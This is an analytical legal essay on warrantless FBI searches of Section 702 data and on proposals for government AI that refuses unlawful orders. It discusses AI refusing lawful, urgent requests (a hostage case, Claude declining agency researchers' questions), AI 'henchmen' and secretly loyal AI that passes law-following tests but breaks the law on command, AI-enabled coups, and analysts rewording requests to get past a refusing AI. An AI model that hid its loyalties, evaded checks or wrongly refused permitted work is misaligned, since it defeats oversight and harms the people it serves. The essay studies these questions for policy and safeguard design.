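But the judges thought searching the stored messages for Hasbajrami was "a separate Fourth Amendment event" that had to be reasonable in its own right. The Congressional Research Service's *United States v. Hasbajrami and the Warrant Requirement* (2026) gives their three reasons. The first came from *Riley v. California*, in which the Supreme Court ruled that police who lawfully take a phone during an arrest still need a warrant to look through it. The second was the size of the Section 702 database, which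 made a search for an American look "more like a general warrant", the unlimited permission to search that the Fourth Amendment was meant to prevent. The third was that a search lets the government gather material about an American it is already investigating, even though it could not have targeted that person in the first place.

The judges also thought it mattered who was searching and whose files they searched. An FBI agent searching the FBI's own files is doing ordinary police work, but the same agent searching a larger database that another agency built for intelligence raises harder questions.

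The government mainly argues that it already has the messages, so querying the database collects nothing new. It adds that an analyst may be entitled to read the same emails while reviewing the foreign target's account. A federal judge in Oregon accepted a version of this argument in 2014 and ruled that querying was not a separate search.

The comparison with *Riley* has a weakness. Police who take a phone need a warrant to read anything on it, whereas an NSA analyst may read the businessman's whole mailbox without one, including the engineer's emails. The government told the trial court that requiring a warrant for messages that analysts had already reviewed would be "anomalous".

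But reading the businessman's mailbox to learn about him is different from searching the database to learn about her. The analyst reading his mailbox sees her messages because of what the government suspects about him. An agent who searches for her has chosen her, often for a different investigation, and may see her messages to several targets together. The Second Circuit's position therefore seems more convincing than the government's, although it doesn't follow that every search needs a judge. The judges left that open and, in a passage that Lawfare quotes, called such matters "difficult and sensitive questions".

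### The ruling that the searches needed a warrant

At the hearing in the Second Circuit, the government would neither confirm nor deny that it had searched for Hasbajrami. The judges sent the case back to the trial court to find out. It turned out that the FBI had run dozens of searches for him in 2011.

In *United States v. Hasbajrami*, DeArcy Hall (2025) became the first federal judge to rule that searches of Section 702 data had required a warrant. She signed the decision in December 2024, and the court released a redacted version on 21 January 2025.

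She reasoned that if searching stored messages is a separate Fourth Amendment event, the usual rule applies and the government needs a warrant unless an exception covers the search. The government relied on the *foreign intelligence exception*, which the Court of Review had recognized in 2008 for surveillance of foreign powers and their agents abroad. To use it, the government had to show two things:

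1. The search served a purpose beyond ordinary law enforcement. DeArcy Hall agreed that protecting national security met this test.
2. Getting a warrant would have hindered that purpose. She found that the government had not even tried to explain how.

Courts had accepted the exception for live surveillance partly because a message might disappear before officials could obtain a warrant. But the messages in this case were already in a database. The FBI had searched them over many months, and the government described nothing that required agents to act quickly. In a real emergency, officials could have used the attorney general's emergency procedure, as they did against Hasbajrami in September 2011.

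The judge also found that the searches would have been unreasonable even if the exception had applied. She weighed the strong public interest in stopping terrorism against the privacy of emails, the number of searches the FBI had run and how long it kept running them. The government had not identified most of the search terms or what the searches returned, and she said a fuller record might have changed her mind.

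The judge still allowed the evidence against Hasbajrami because the agents had followed rules approved by the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, and in 2011 they had no way to know that a judge would later require a warrant. She limited her ruling to his case and declined to decide whether the rules Congress adopted in 2018 were constitutional.

In his second appeal, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), which campaigns for digital rights, and the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) filed a joint brief supporting the warrant ruling. In the brief, EFF (2025) argued that the searches lacked "the core safeguards" that courts look for when they judge electronic surveillance. The Second Circuit heard the appeal on 28 April 2026, according to the ACLU (2026).

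The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court takes the opposite view. It held in 2024 that searching the data for an American does not require a warrant, because the rules on targeting, handling and searching satisfy the Fourth Amendment. The court was judging the whole program in advance, including its safeguards, while DeArcy Hall was judging particular searches for one man after they happened. That difference explains only part of the disagreement, because a program can have reasonable rules and still permit a search that needs a warrant.

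If the Second Circuit agrees with her, both views could apply at once. The Congressional Research Service expects that the FBI could still search without a warrant under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's ruling, but that trial judges in the Second Circuit could exclude the resulting evidence.

It is also unclear how much her approach would protect people. Some commentators fear that the government, now that it knows it must explain why a warrant would cause delay, could easily do so. An agent would at least have to explain the urgency to a judge, but usually only if the case came to trial, and most people the FBI searches for are never prosecuted.

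### Searching before there is probable cause

The practical objection to a warrant is that agents often search because they do not yet have probable cause. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence says these searches are often the first step in assessing a threat. FBI Director Kash Patel similarly argued at his confirmation hearing that a warrant requirement "in real time" did not fit with protecting Americans.

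Suppose the FBI finds the engineer's number in the businessman's phone. She might be his supplier, his victim or an old friend. The agent thinks her emails would show which, but a judge would want evidence that she was working for a foreign power before letting the agent read them. The agent would have to look for that evidence elsewhere and might never find it.

Supporters of a warrant can reply that this is what the Fourth Amendment is for. In an ordinary fraud case, an agent may not read a woman's emails to find out whether he should suspect her of fraud. However, the engineer has written to someone the government has good reason to watch, so her case differs somewhat from that of an American chosen at random. The disagreement is about how much suspicion that contact should create.

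Of the 7,413 terms the FBI used to search for Americans in 2025, 3,934 (53%) concerned targets or subjects of an investigation and 786 (11%) concerned victims, according to *Section 702 by the Numbers*. The other 2,693 (36%) were in neither group. Agents would probably find it easiest to show probable cause for people they were already investigating, although the FBI can open an investigation on less evidence than probable cause requires. They could almost never show it for victims of hacking, since the victims have done nothing wrong, so a warrant rule would need another way to let the FBI help them.

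Staff at the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board say that searches for Americans have helped avert several threats to life and critical infrastructure since 2023. This is good evidence that the searches are useful, but not that a warrant requirement would have prevented them. In some cases, agents may have had probable cause, or an emergency that allowed them to search without a warrant.

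The FBI's recent compliance record does not settle whether searches should require a warrant, because the query standard is lower than probable cause and agents do not have to persuade anyone outside the executive branch. When the FBI was searching for thousands of donors and visitors, critics could argue that a judge would have stopped it. Such searches are now rare, so the case for a warrant depends more on whether Americans should have an independent judge and a higher standard even when the FBI follows its rules.

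### The divided board, the tied vote and the new bills

In September 2023 the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board voted three to two for a report urging Congress to make agencies get the court's approval in connection with searches for Americans. Beth Williams, who later became the Board's only remaining member, dissented.

On 12 April 2024 the House of Representatives voted 212 to 212 on an amendment that would have required a warrant. A tie defeats an amendment, so RISAA became law without it. The amendment had three exceptions:

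- an emergency that threatened someone's life or safety
- consent from the American concerned
- searches for known malicious software, using technical signs of a cyberattack.

These exceptions answer some of the practical objections. The FBI could ask a hacking victim for permission, or search for the hackers' software instead of her name. The exceptions would not help the agent who found the engineer's number in the businessman's phone, because he has no emergency and does not want to tell her that he is looking into her.

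A warrant requirement was still at issue in the 2026 renewal debate. The Congressional Research Service lists three bills, S. 3893 and S. 4082 in the Senate and H.R. 7901 in the House, that would require a warrant to access Americans' information collected under Section 702. Congress would not have to wait for the Second Circuit because, as the service points out, it can give Americans more protection than the Fourth Amendment requires, for example by writing a narrower foreign intelligence exception than the one in the Hasbajrami ruling.

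### Whether the judges could handle the work

The government told DeArcy Hall that the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court would face "a staggering burden" if every search needed a warrant. She replied that the burden of getting a warrant does not by itself excuse the government from needing one. She did not estimate how many applications there would be.

The government's description would have been fair for 2021. The FBI used almost three million search terms for Americans that year, or nearly 12,000 per working day, assuming 250 working days a year. In 2025 it used 7,413, or about 30 per working day, which is still far more than the court handles now. The court received 257 applications for individual electronic surveillance and physical searches in 2025, about one per working day.

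Requiring an order only to read the results would mean fewer applications, because many searches find nothing. In 2024 and 2025, between 28% and 38% of searches for Americans returned any Section 702 information, according to *Section 702 by the Numbers*. Some of those returned only details such as who sent a message and when, so the share that returned the text of a message may be lower.

| What would need an order | Applications a year | Per working day |
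|---|---|---|
| Every FBI search term for an American | 7,413 | 30 |
| Only those that return something, at 38% | 2,817 | 11 |
| Only those that return something, at 28% | 2,076 | 8 |
| For comparison, applications for individual surveillance and searches in 2025 | 257 | 1 |

If one judge on duty handled all 30 applications in an eight-hour day, each would get 16 minutes. With eight to eleven applications, each would get 44 minutes to an hour. That seems like enough time for a simple request, but the court's lawyers now spend days discussing some wiretap applications with the government. Eleven part-time judges could not give thousands of searches that much attention.

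The real number could be lower than the table suggests. One order could cover the engineer's name, email address and telephone number, which count as three search terms. Exceptions for emergencies and consent would reduce it further. Agents would also give up some searches rather than apply for an order, as they seem to have done when RISAA began requiring approval in advance. That would reduce the court's work, but some of those searches might have been worth running.

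The number of orders could also be higher, because the NSA, the CIA and the National Counterterrorism Center used another 7,724 search terms for Americans in 2025. If those agencies needed orders too, the total would be 15,137, or about 60 per working day. Their searches may also return results more often than the FBI's, because the NSA can search far more of the data.

The Justice Department might struggle with the workload before the judges did, because someone has to set out the facts and a government lawyer has to check them before an application reaches the court. Agents already write down their reasons for searching for an American, and a supervisor or lawyer reviews them, but showing probable cause would take longer. Congress could pay for more lawyers and let more judges hear applications. The court has approved searches one at a time before, when it decided which telephone numbers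 the NSA could use to search phone records.

Given these figures, workload is a good reason to add staff and to require an order only for reading the results, but a weak reason to reject a warrant requirement altogether. The lack of probable cause at the start of an investigation is a more serious problem, because more staff would not solve it.

### When the law requires no order

Under the 2018 rule, a warrant-checking AI would occasionally have had a court order to check for. If an agent had tried to open the engineer's messages in the mortgage fraud case, the AI could have asked for the order and refused when the agent had none. It might have prevented the handful of violations the government reported, if the agents had told it the truth about their purpose.

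That rule no longer exists. If the FBI agent now asks the AI to search for the engineer because she may be supplying a foreign weapons program, he needs a written reason and approval from within the FBI, but not a judge's order. The AI would let him read her emails if it applied the law as the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court reads it. If it refused because it found no order, it would be enforcing a rule that the House failed to pass.

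## Proposals for government AI that refuses to act without lawful authority

Some scholars want government AI systems to refuse every seriously illegal act, whether or not the law requires a judge's order. An AI built to their plan would refuse to run the FBI agent's search for the engineer if an FBI lawyer hadn't approved it. They worry most about government leaders giving illegal orders that software carries out.

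### The argument for AI that refuses

O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Law-Following AI*, call for AI agents that serve their users loyally but will not break the law for them. They use "AI agents" to mean systems that can do computer work as well as a human expert, and they call a system that obeys illegal orders an "AI henchman". *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) traces the idea to the ordinary law of agency, under which a person who acts for someone else must still obey the law.

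Illegal surveillance has usually needed many people. If the head of an agency wants to read the messages of a journalist who has embarrassed him, an analyst has to run the search and a lawyer has to approve it. Technicians can see the logs, and auditors check them later. Any of these people might refuse or tell Congress. If obedient AI agents did all four jobs, the agency head would not need anyone's cooperation.

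Human officials also have personal reasons not to break the law. They can go to prison for deliberately violating someone's constitutional rights, and victims can sometimes sue them, although legal immunity blocks many of these suits. An AI henchman would not face these penalties, and would avoid breaking the law only when its boss might get into trouble.

O'Keefe and colleagues give the example of a prison warden who forges a doctor's note to stop a prisoner's medicine, permanently damaging the prisoner's eyesight. The prisoner can sue a human warden. If an AI warden did the same thing, the prisoner might have nobody to sue, because the relevant law covers only "persons" and the state may be immune.

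Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar apply similar reasoning to the seizure of power in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). A would-be dictator needs the cooperation of soldiers, police and officials, but AI could replace enough of them that he would no longer need it. They also warn that someone who helps build an AI could make it secretly loyal to himself. Such a system might follow the law in every test and break it when he asked.

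The law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2025) argues in *The Unitary Artificial Executive* that AI will concentrate power in the presidency. An abstract of his paper from the Law and Technology Workshop (2025) lists five ways this could happen, including weaker oversight of national security. DiNapoli (2026) quotes his claim that the "real constraint on presidential power has always been practical, not constitutional". A president can't watch every federal employee, and many of them have their own views about what the law allows. In Executive Functions' *Executive Power in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Rozenshtein discusses how AI might serve as a presidential "oracle" across the agencies, leaving less room for officials to deliberate.

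O'Keefe and colleagues doubt that it is wise to keep AI agents out of sensitive government work, the simplest response, though they take no firm position. The public would lose the benefits of faster administration, the government may need trusted AI to supervise other AI, and foreign rivals may use AI agents anyway. These reasons are weaker when the work is searching Section 702 data for Americans, because the FBI runs about 30 of those searches per working day, which its human staff can manage.

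### How often officials refused

The history of American surveillance only partly supports the idea that people stop illegal programs. Operation SHAMROCK lasted thirty years, although the telegraph companies' lawyers had warned that it would be illegal in peacetime. In 2017 the FBI searched for more than 70,000 identifiers against its lawyers' advice. Most of the FBI staff who ran improper searches thought the searches were allowed, so they never had to decide whether to refuse.

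Still, it may take only one person to expose a program. If each person involved has a 2% chance of refusing or reporting it, the chance that at least one of 50 people does so is 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64%. With three people, it is about 6%. The first figure is probably too high, because colleagues rely on the same legal advice and see one another going along. But the comparison shows how much secrecy a government could gain by replacing most of its staff, even if few of them would have objected.

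If officials rarely refuse, obedient software would remove less protection than O'Keefe and colleagues fear, and software that did refuse would be a larger improvement on the present system. But thousands of copies of one AI model would tend to make the same mistake, a weakness that a varied workforce lacks. The NSA's automated alert list misapplied the court's rule every day for more than two years.

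An AI could also refuse a request without reporting it. The agency head could then ask a willing employee, or use different software, without anyone outside the agency finding out. The FBI's improper searches came to light because Justice Department reviewers told the court about them. An AI's refusals would be much more useful if an independent auditor could read a record of them.

Secrecy makes such auditing difficult. In her 2025 book *The Double Black Box*, the law professor Ashley Deeks argues that AI adds a second layer of obscurity to national security work. Classification already hides what agencies do from the public, and AI may produce results that even the officials using it cannot explain. A refusing AI would have the same problem, since outsiders might not learn what it had refused or how it had interpreted the law. Secrecy already limits outside review of human judges, since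 the public still cannot read the court's March 2026 opinion on filter tools.

### Who decides what the law is

Older proposals assumed that programmers would translate legal rules into computer code. In a 2020 paper on the law of armed conflict, Deeks pointed out that the programmers of autonomous weapons would have to encode every applicable rule, since no human would step in before the weapon acted. O'Keefe and colleagues think modern AI can read the law in ordinary language, look up changes and consult a lawyer in hard cases. The AI would still need a way to choose between competing interpretations.

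The AI could rely on its own legal judgment, but it might then reach a conclusion that hardly any lawyer accepts and act on it throughout the government. It could instead predict how a court would rule, as federal judges sometimes must predict how a state's highest court would decide a question of state law. O'Keefe and colleagues would not let the AI base that prediction on its ability to bribe the judge or hide evidence.

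Predicting how a court would rule works badly for surveillance, because many rules that bind the executive branch never come before a court. When courts do rule, they can disagree, so the AI would have to know which judge's ruling to predict. For example, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court and Judge DeArcy Hall disagreed about whether searches of Section 702 data require a warrant.

A more serious difficulty is that the president can issue interpretations of the law that bind the whole executive branch, although the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel usually does this for him. O'Keefe and colleagues leave open whether Congress could require the executive branch to use AI that sometimes rejects those interpretations.

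Requiring a government AI to accept the executive branch's view of the law has major drawbacks, and so does letting it reject that view. After the September 11 attacks, the executive branch collected Americans' phone records for years on its own authority. An AI that had to accept the executive's view would have helped collect them. But if the AI could reject that view, software built by a private company could overrule an elected president's lawyers on a question that no court had settled.

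The scenario *AI 2027*, which O'Keefe and colleagues cite, suggests that military AI could sit out a genuine constitutional crisis and leave it to human soldiers. Abstaining makes sense in a coup, because the plotters need active help. It is less neutral in surveillance, where an AI that declines to collect messages in effect sides with those who think the collection is illegal.

Courts could also gain too much power. If every government AI followed the latest ruling, one trial judge could change the behavior of the whole executive branch overnight. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that disputes about the law governing these systems should go first to a panel of randomly chosen trial judges.

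Even a clear rule may work poorly for AI. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) warns that some acts are harmless when people do them but harmful at the speed and scale of AI. The rules for Section 702 data may have this problem, because they restrict searching the data for an American's communications but let an agent read through a foreign target's messages by hand.

The FBI receives data from about 3% of the 349,823 targets, or roughly 10,500. If it held 5,000 messages for each, it would have about 52 million. A person reading one message a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need more than 430 years to read them all. An AI could read them all and summarize what they contain about each American, perhaps without running anything that counts as a query. The minimization procedures would still limit what the FBI could keep and share, and the court's secret 2026 ruling might cover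 such summaries. But an AI that followed only the query rules could still do what Congress wrote those rules to control.

*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* also points out that many laws depend on intent, which is hard to attribute to a machine. For example, an agency may not target a foreigner as a pretext for reading an American's messages. If an AI chose the businessman abroad because his mailbox held many of the engineer's emails, it is unclear whose motive a court would examine.

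### When a refusal could cost lives

An AI that can refuse illegal orders can also refuse a legal one by mistake. Suppose kidnappers are holding an American abroad, and an FBI agent asks an AI to search for her telephone number. The AI refuses because it finds no lawyer's approval. But the law lets the FBI search without prior approval when this could help save a life, so the AI has misapplied the law, and the hostage could die as a result.

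FISA has exceptions for most emergencies of this kind, so an AI that applied them correctly would seldom block urgent surveillance. The objection therefore applies mainly to unreliable AI. An official could still invent an emergency to get around the check, but Congress accepted that risk for human officials when it allowed emergency wiretaps. An AI could likewise proceed on the attorney general's authorization and make sure the judge was informed.

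O'Keefe and colleagues say that an AI should probably, in some cases, take an action that it predicts may be unlawful, because people do not follow every law perfectly and it can be hard to predict how a law applies. This flexibility makes dangerous refusals less likely, but it also gives a persuasive official more room to talk the AI into something illegal.

They think the most significant objection may be that testing every system for obedience to the law would slow the government's adoption of AI. They expect that careful design can solve this but have not yet offered a design. The harm from a mistaken refusal also depends on how many trained people an agency keeps. The delay is a few minutes if an analyst can run the search herself, but much longer if the agency has dismissed its analysts.

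### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The question of whether an AI may refuse the government reached the courts in 2026. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million but did not allow the Pentagon to use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", as MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal* reports, and would not let a supplier decide how it used technology it had acquired.

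The talks broke down, and on 27 February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, while Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk. The government had previously reserved that label for foreign adversaries, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*. Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws.

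In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. She found that the government had punished the company for publicly criticizing it. She also found that Anthropic had no backdoor access to models deployed in national security systems, which weakened the claim that it might sabotage them. Days before Hegseth called the company a risk, he proposed using emergency powers to make it supply its technology.

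The federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon on 25 September. The government had shown that Claude refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and that Anthropic had said a possible military operation would violate its terms of use. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the court accepted as reasonable the Pentagon's fear that people might die if Claude refused to cooperate during an operation.

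The majority accepted that Anthropic might have "noble intentions", but thought the law depended on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in the Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The ruling lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' defense work, but does not bar Claude from the rest of the government.

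On 13 October Anthropic asked all the D.C. Circuit's active judges to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026). *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that Leon Panetta, a former CIA director, supported the request and that the government opposed it on 18 November, saying the case raised no legal question of broad significance. Two days later Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would probably agree to rehear the case.

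Anthropic's ban on mass domestic surveillance applies even where such surveillance is legal, whereas a law-following AI would help with any surveillance the law allows. The Pentagon did not claim a right to use Claude illegally.

Even so, the D.C. Circuit's reasoning could cause trouble for a company that chose to build law-following AI. The court was concerned that Claude might refuse during an operation, and a law-following AI might refuse too. The Pentagon would have a weaker case for excluding such an AI if Congress had required the refusals.

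In Homeland Security Newswire's *Judge Rules DOD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic*, Matthew Guariglia of the EFF, which supported Anthropic in court, argues that Americans should not have to rely on private companies to protect them from surveillance, and he blames Congress for failing to write limits into law. This is a fair criticism of the contracts on both sides, since a company can change its policy or the Pentagon can switch suppliers.

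OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon as Anthropic's talks collapsed, and announced amended terms in early March. The terms allow all lawful uses but, consistent with laws including FISA, bar the Pentagon from intentionally using the system for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons. This ban includes tracking Americans with commercially purchased data. OpenAI said the NSA and the Pentagon's other intelligence agencies could not use its services under the agreement unless the contract was changed again.

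The word "intentionally" leaves room for argument. The government describes its collection of Americans' messages under Section 702 as incidental, and might say that a later search of those messages is lawful foreign intelligence work rather than domestic surveillance. OpenAI also said it would run its own safety software on the system, including programs that classify requests. These might block some forbidden uses, but OpenAI did not say they would check for a court order.

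### Promises, bans and checks

Both sides of this dispute call their terms safeguards, but the terms would have different effects if an FBI agent asked an AI to search for the engineer.

| Limit | Example | What happens to the agent's request |
|---|---|---|
| A promise of lawful use | The Pentagon's "all lawful purposes" | It goes ahead if the agency's lawyers think it is legal |
| A developer's ban on a use | Anthropic's ban on mass domestic surveillance | It probably goes ahead, because one search is not mass surveillance |
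| A technical check before each act | The NSA's 2009 block on unapproved phone numbers | It goes ahead only if the software finds the required approval |

An agency's promise to use AI lawfully adds little to the law it already has to obey, though the developer might be able to end the contract if the agency breaks that promise. A developer's ban on certain uses can protect people where the law does not, but the developer may never learn that an agency has violated the ban, especially on a classified network.

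As of early December 2026, no public statute, bill or contract appears to require an AI system to confirm a court order before each act. The warrant bills in Congress would require a court order for more searches, but agencies could comply without such a system. The closest precedents are ordinary software, such as the NSA's block and the FBI's block on searches meant only to find evidence of a crime.

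Scholars who want law-following AI have proposed testing whether it obeys the law, but not quite a rule that it check for a court order. O'Keefe and colleagues would have the government test an AI before deployment and use it only if it scored high enough for obedience to the law. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, likewise want proof that an AI agent will obey the law even when someone tells it not to. Such tests measure how the AI tends to behave, but they don't make it look for the order each time a government agent requests a search.

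O'Keefe and colleagues suggest other ways to enforce the idea. Courts could cancel official decisions made by AI henchmen, and Congress could let their victims sue the federal government. The government could also run its agents only on chips that reject uncertified AI. Canceling a decision would do little for the engineer, because the agent would already have read her emails, and a right to sue would help her only if she found out.

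These proposals are still ideas for research. More than forty scholars discussed them in August 2025, and the Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) is not intended as a consensus statement. O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter set out a further research agenda in *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law* (May 2026) because they thought the danger had received too little attention.

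Outsiders know little about what a check would have to control, because the agencies rarely disclose how they use AI on surveillance data. Most federal agencies must publish a yearly list of their AI uses, but the White House budget office's 2025 rules exempt the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies. The best-documented example is the FBI's Query Assistant, which the Inspector General described before its planned launch. The court records in the Anthropic case show that researchers at one agency questioned Claude, but not whether any agency has let an AI read raw Section 702 data.

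## What the AI would have to check, step by step

In a hypothetical request, an FBI analyst asks an AI assistant to summarize what a businessman abroad has written since January and to list everything an engineer in Ohio wrote to him. The NSA is targeting the businessman under Section 702, and the FBI holds his messages because he is relevant to one of its national security investigations. The engineer is American, and no judge has issued an order against her.

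A warrant-checking AI would have to work out what the request involves, find out which approval the law requires, and get a reliable record of that approval. It would then compare the record with the request, decide whether to go ahead, and log what it did. People or simpler software have failed at each of these steps under FISA.

### Classifying the request

The analyst's request has two parts. To summarize the businessman's messages, the AI has to retrieve them with his email address. This query doesn't need a lawyer's approval because he is a foreigner. To list what the engineer wrote, the AI has to pick out an American's messages, so the stricter rules apply. An AI that treated the whole request as being about the businessman would skip those rules.

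The FBI made much the same mistake with its participants filter. The safest design would count any step that narrows the results to one American as a search for that person. The court did so in March 2026, according to IBTimes UK.

The AI also has to recognize that the engineer is an American, which her email address doesn't show. FBI staff often get this wrong, according to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025). The government's quarterly report of December 2024 listed 2,275 FBI searches for Americans. It also listed 56 searches wrongly recorded as not involving an American and 261 wrongly recorded as involving one, although 113 of the 261 were deliberately labeled that way for system updates and testing.

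The 56 errors matter more, because the wrong label removes the protections for Americans. An AI could look for clues to nationality in other records, but a request for "the woman in Ohio who sells valves" might identify the engineer without using her name. When the AI is unsure, it should assume the person is American, because if it is wrong, the analyst has only filled out an unnecessary form.

### Finding which approval the law requires

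The FBI now needs a written reason and a lawyer's approval to search for the engineer. If Congress passed one of the warrant bills, the FBI would need a court order. Judges disagree about whether the Constitution requires a warrant for such searches, and the AI should not try to settle that question.

One solution would be for government lawyers to write a list of rules and submit it to the court each year with the querying procedures. For each kind of act, the list would include who must approve it, how long the approval lasts and which exceptions apply. The AI would look up the rule instead of working it out from the statute. An AI that searched only the current statute would not find Section 702, although the court's approval is still in force.

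People can still misread a list of rules, as NSA staff misread the court's phrase "archived data" when they designed the alert list. The lawyers, engineers and judges could reduce this risk by agreeing on the correct response to sample requests, such as the one about the businessman and the engineer. If an engineer's answer differed from the judge's, they would discover the misunderstanding before anyone used the system.

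### Getting a record of the approval

If the analyst tells the AI that a lawyer has approved the search, the AI should not accept this or rely on a form that the analyst can fill in. In the FBI's present system, the person running the search types in the lawyer's name and the date. It would be better for the lawyer to enter the approval in a separate record that the analyst can read but not change.

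A court order can also be hard to verify. *WarrInt* (Ukani, Greer and colleagues, 2026) examined how technology companies check the warrants they receive in criminal cases. These warrants are ordinary documents with no built-in proof that they are genuine. In September 2023, Verizon gave a woman's address to her stalker after receiving a forged warrant. A company usually can't ask the court whether a warrant is real, because most are under seal and clerks aren't allowed to discuss them.

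A *digital signature* could expose a forged order, but routine paperwork would also invalidate the signature on a genuine one. The judge would use a secret key to produce a code from the text of the order. Anyone could then use a matching public key to confirm that the code came from the judge and that no one had changed the text. But clerks routinely add case numbers and stamps after a judge signs, and officials print and scan the documents, so the code would no longer match. Ukani and colleagues designed a system that tolerates such harmless changes and shows a company's staff which parts of an order may have been altered. In their tests on real and modified documents, it identified every attempted forgery.

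The FISA court could probably use ordinary digital signatures, because it is a single court that handles a few hundred applications a year, while the criminal system has 94 federal districts with their own practices. The court could keep a register of signed orders that the agencies can read but not alter. The AI would have to check the register for every request, because the signature on a saved copy would still be valid after a judge had changed or withdrawn the order.

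The AI could not tell from a signature whether the FBI had told the judge the truth. Ukani and colleagues likewise say their system is not designed to stop officers who deceive judges.

### Comparing the approval with the request

Suppose the lawyer has approved a search for the engineer's work address, to find out which parts the businessman ordered from her. The AI has to check that the person, data, purpose and dates of the search match the approval.

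If the AI also searched for her private address, it would exceed the approval even though it had the right person. Software can catch this easily, along with typing errors, by comparing the search term with the approved one.

To match the data to the approval, the AI needs to know how the government obtained each message. The approval covers Section 702 data, but the FBI also holds data it collected under individual orders. One NSA tool mixed restricted phone records with other data, so analysts could not tell them apart. Every message would therefore need a permanent label showing which law and certification the government used to collect it.

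Purpose is the hardest to check because the AI can't know the analyst's motives. It could compare the written reason with the case file and notice, for example, that the FBI had closed the investigation months ago. But if the case were open and the reason plausible, the AI would have trouble telling whether the analyst was also curious about the engineer's private life.

The dates on the order are simple to check, but each message also has its own time limit. The FBI generally has five years after the certification expires to delete raw Section 702 data that nobody has reviewed. A coding error in a November 2020 software update stopped the automatic deletion of emails and chats without attachments. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court reports that the FBI kept 72,391,011 items too long, some from individual orders and some from Section 702. FBI staff opened 130,514 items after the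 deletion date, and the FBI shared information from them 193 times. An AI could therefore find a valid approval, run the right search and still return a message that the FBI should have deleted.

### Acting, holding or refusing

The AI could summarize the businessman's messages straight away but withhold the engineer's emails until a lawyer approved the search. It should tell the analyst what is missing, because an unexplained refusal may lead them to give up on a proper search. It should refuse outright if the written reason could never meet the standard, such as wanting to know whether the engineer would be a reliable tenant.

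However, the summary could reveal what the AI was withholding. If the businessman buys most of his parts from the engineer, a summary of his messages will also describe hers. A summary with a paragraph on each of his contacts would give the analyst most of the list without a lawyer's approval. The AI could describe the deals and refer to her as "a U.S. supplier", but leaving out everything she wrote would make the summary useless for investigating him.

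The AI also needs exceptions for emergencies and for technical work of the kind the NSA's 2009 block stopped by mistake. But exceptions can be too broad. Lawfare reports that in 2018 the court thought the agencies' exemptions for training and oversight were unreasonably broad, and the government narrowed them. Engineers would want a similar exemption to test the AI on real messages, and an analyst could try to pass off an ordinary search as a test.

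After a refusal, some analysts would reword the request until the AI accepted it. One FBI employee avoided an earlier safeguard by labeling an American as a foreigner. The AI should record every version of a request and link them, so that a reviewer can see what changed between the refusal and the approval.

### Logging the result for the court

The log should contain the analyst's exact request, every search the AI ran to answer it, the approval the AI relied on, a list of the messages it returned, and any refusals. The FBI's participants filter kept no record.

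Good records are not much use to the court if they arrive late. The NSA has five business days to tell its overseers after learning that a target is in the United States or is an American. In August 2024 it began moving its compliance reports to a new system. Late notices rose from 63 between June and August to 889 between September and November, with an average delay of about 11 business days. The government thought the new system had delayed the notices but had not caused more mistakes in collection. An AI could avoid most of this delay by sending its log to the court's own system as it worked.

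A detailed log also creates a privacy risk. The FBI monitors its employees' computer activity and believes the monitoring records probably include some raw FISA data. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court found that the FBI had not been enforcing its training requirement for access to those records. If the AI's log included the text of the engineer's emails, it would become another database that someone could search for information about her. The log should identify each message by a reference number instead.

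### Which AI operations count as queries

The rules on searches for Americans apply only if the AI is running a query. FISA defines a query as the "use of one or more terms to retrieve" raw messages or details about them, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. The Congressional Research Service compares running a query to using an internet search engine. The definition fits software that looks up a name or an address, but it is a poor fit for some of what an AI does with messages.

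| What the AI does | Is it a query? |
|---|---|
| Retrieves messages that contain the engineer's address | Yes |
| Searches by meaning for "valve orders from Ohio" | Probably, because the analyst's words serve as search terms |
| Summarizes the businessman's messages | Retrieving them is a query, but summarizing them may not be |
| Ranks the businessman's contacts by importance | Perhaps not, if it ranks messages it has already retrieved |
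| Notices the engineer's name and searches for her unprompted | Yes, although no person chose the term |
| Prepares a profile of everyone in the database | Unclear, at least until someone looks up a profile |

To search by meaning, software turns each message into a long list of numbers, with similar numbers for messages on similar subjects. It does the same with the analyst's question and returns the messages whose numbers are closest. A search for "valve orders from Ohio" might find the engineer's emails even if they never mention Ohio. The analyst may not know that the engineer is the only person who fits the description, so it is hard to say whether the search term identifies a specific American.

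Searching by meaning also makes it harder to limit the results. A search for the engineer's address returns nothing if she never wrote to a target, but software that looks for the closest messages can always find some. If the analyst asks for the 50 closest messages and only three concern valves, the other 47 may come from people with no connection to the case.

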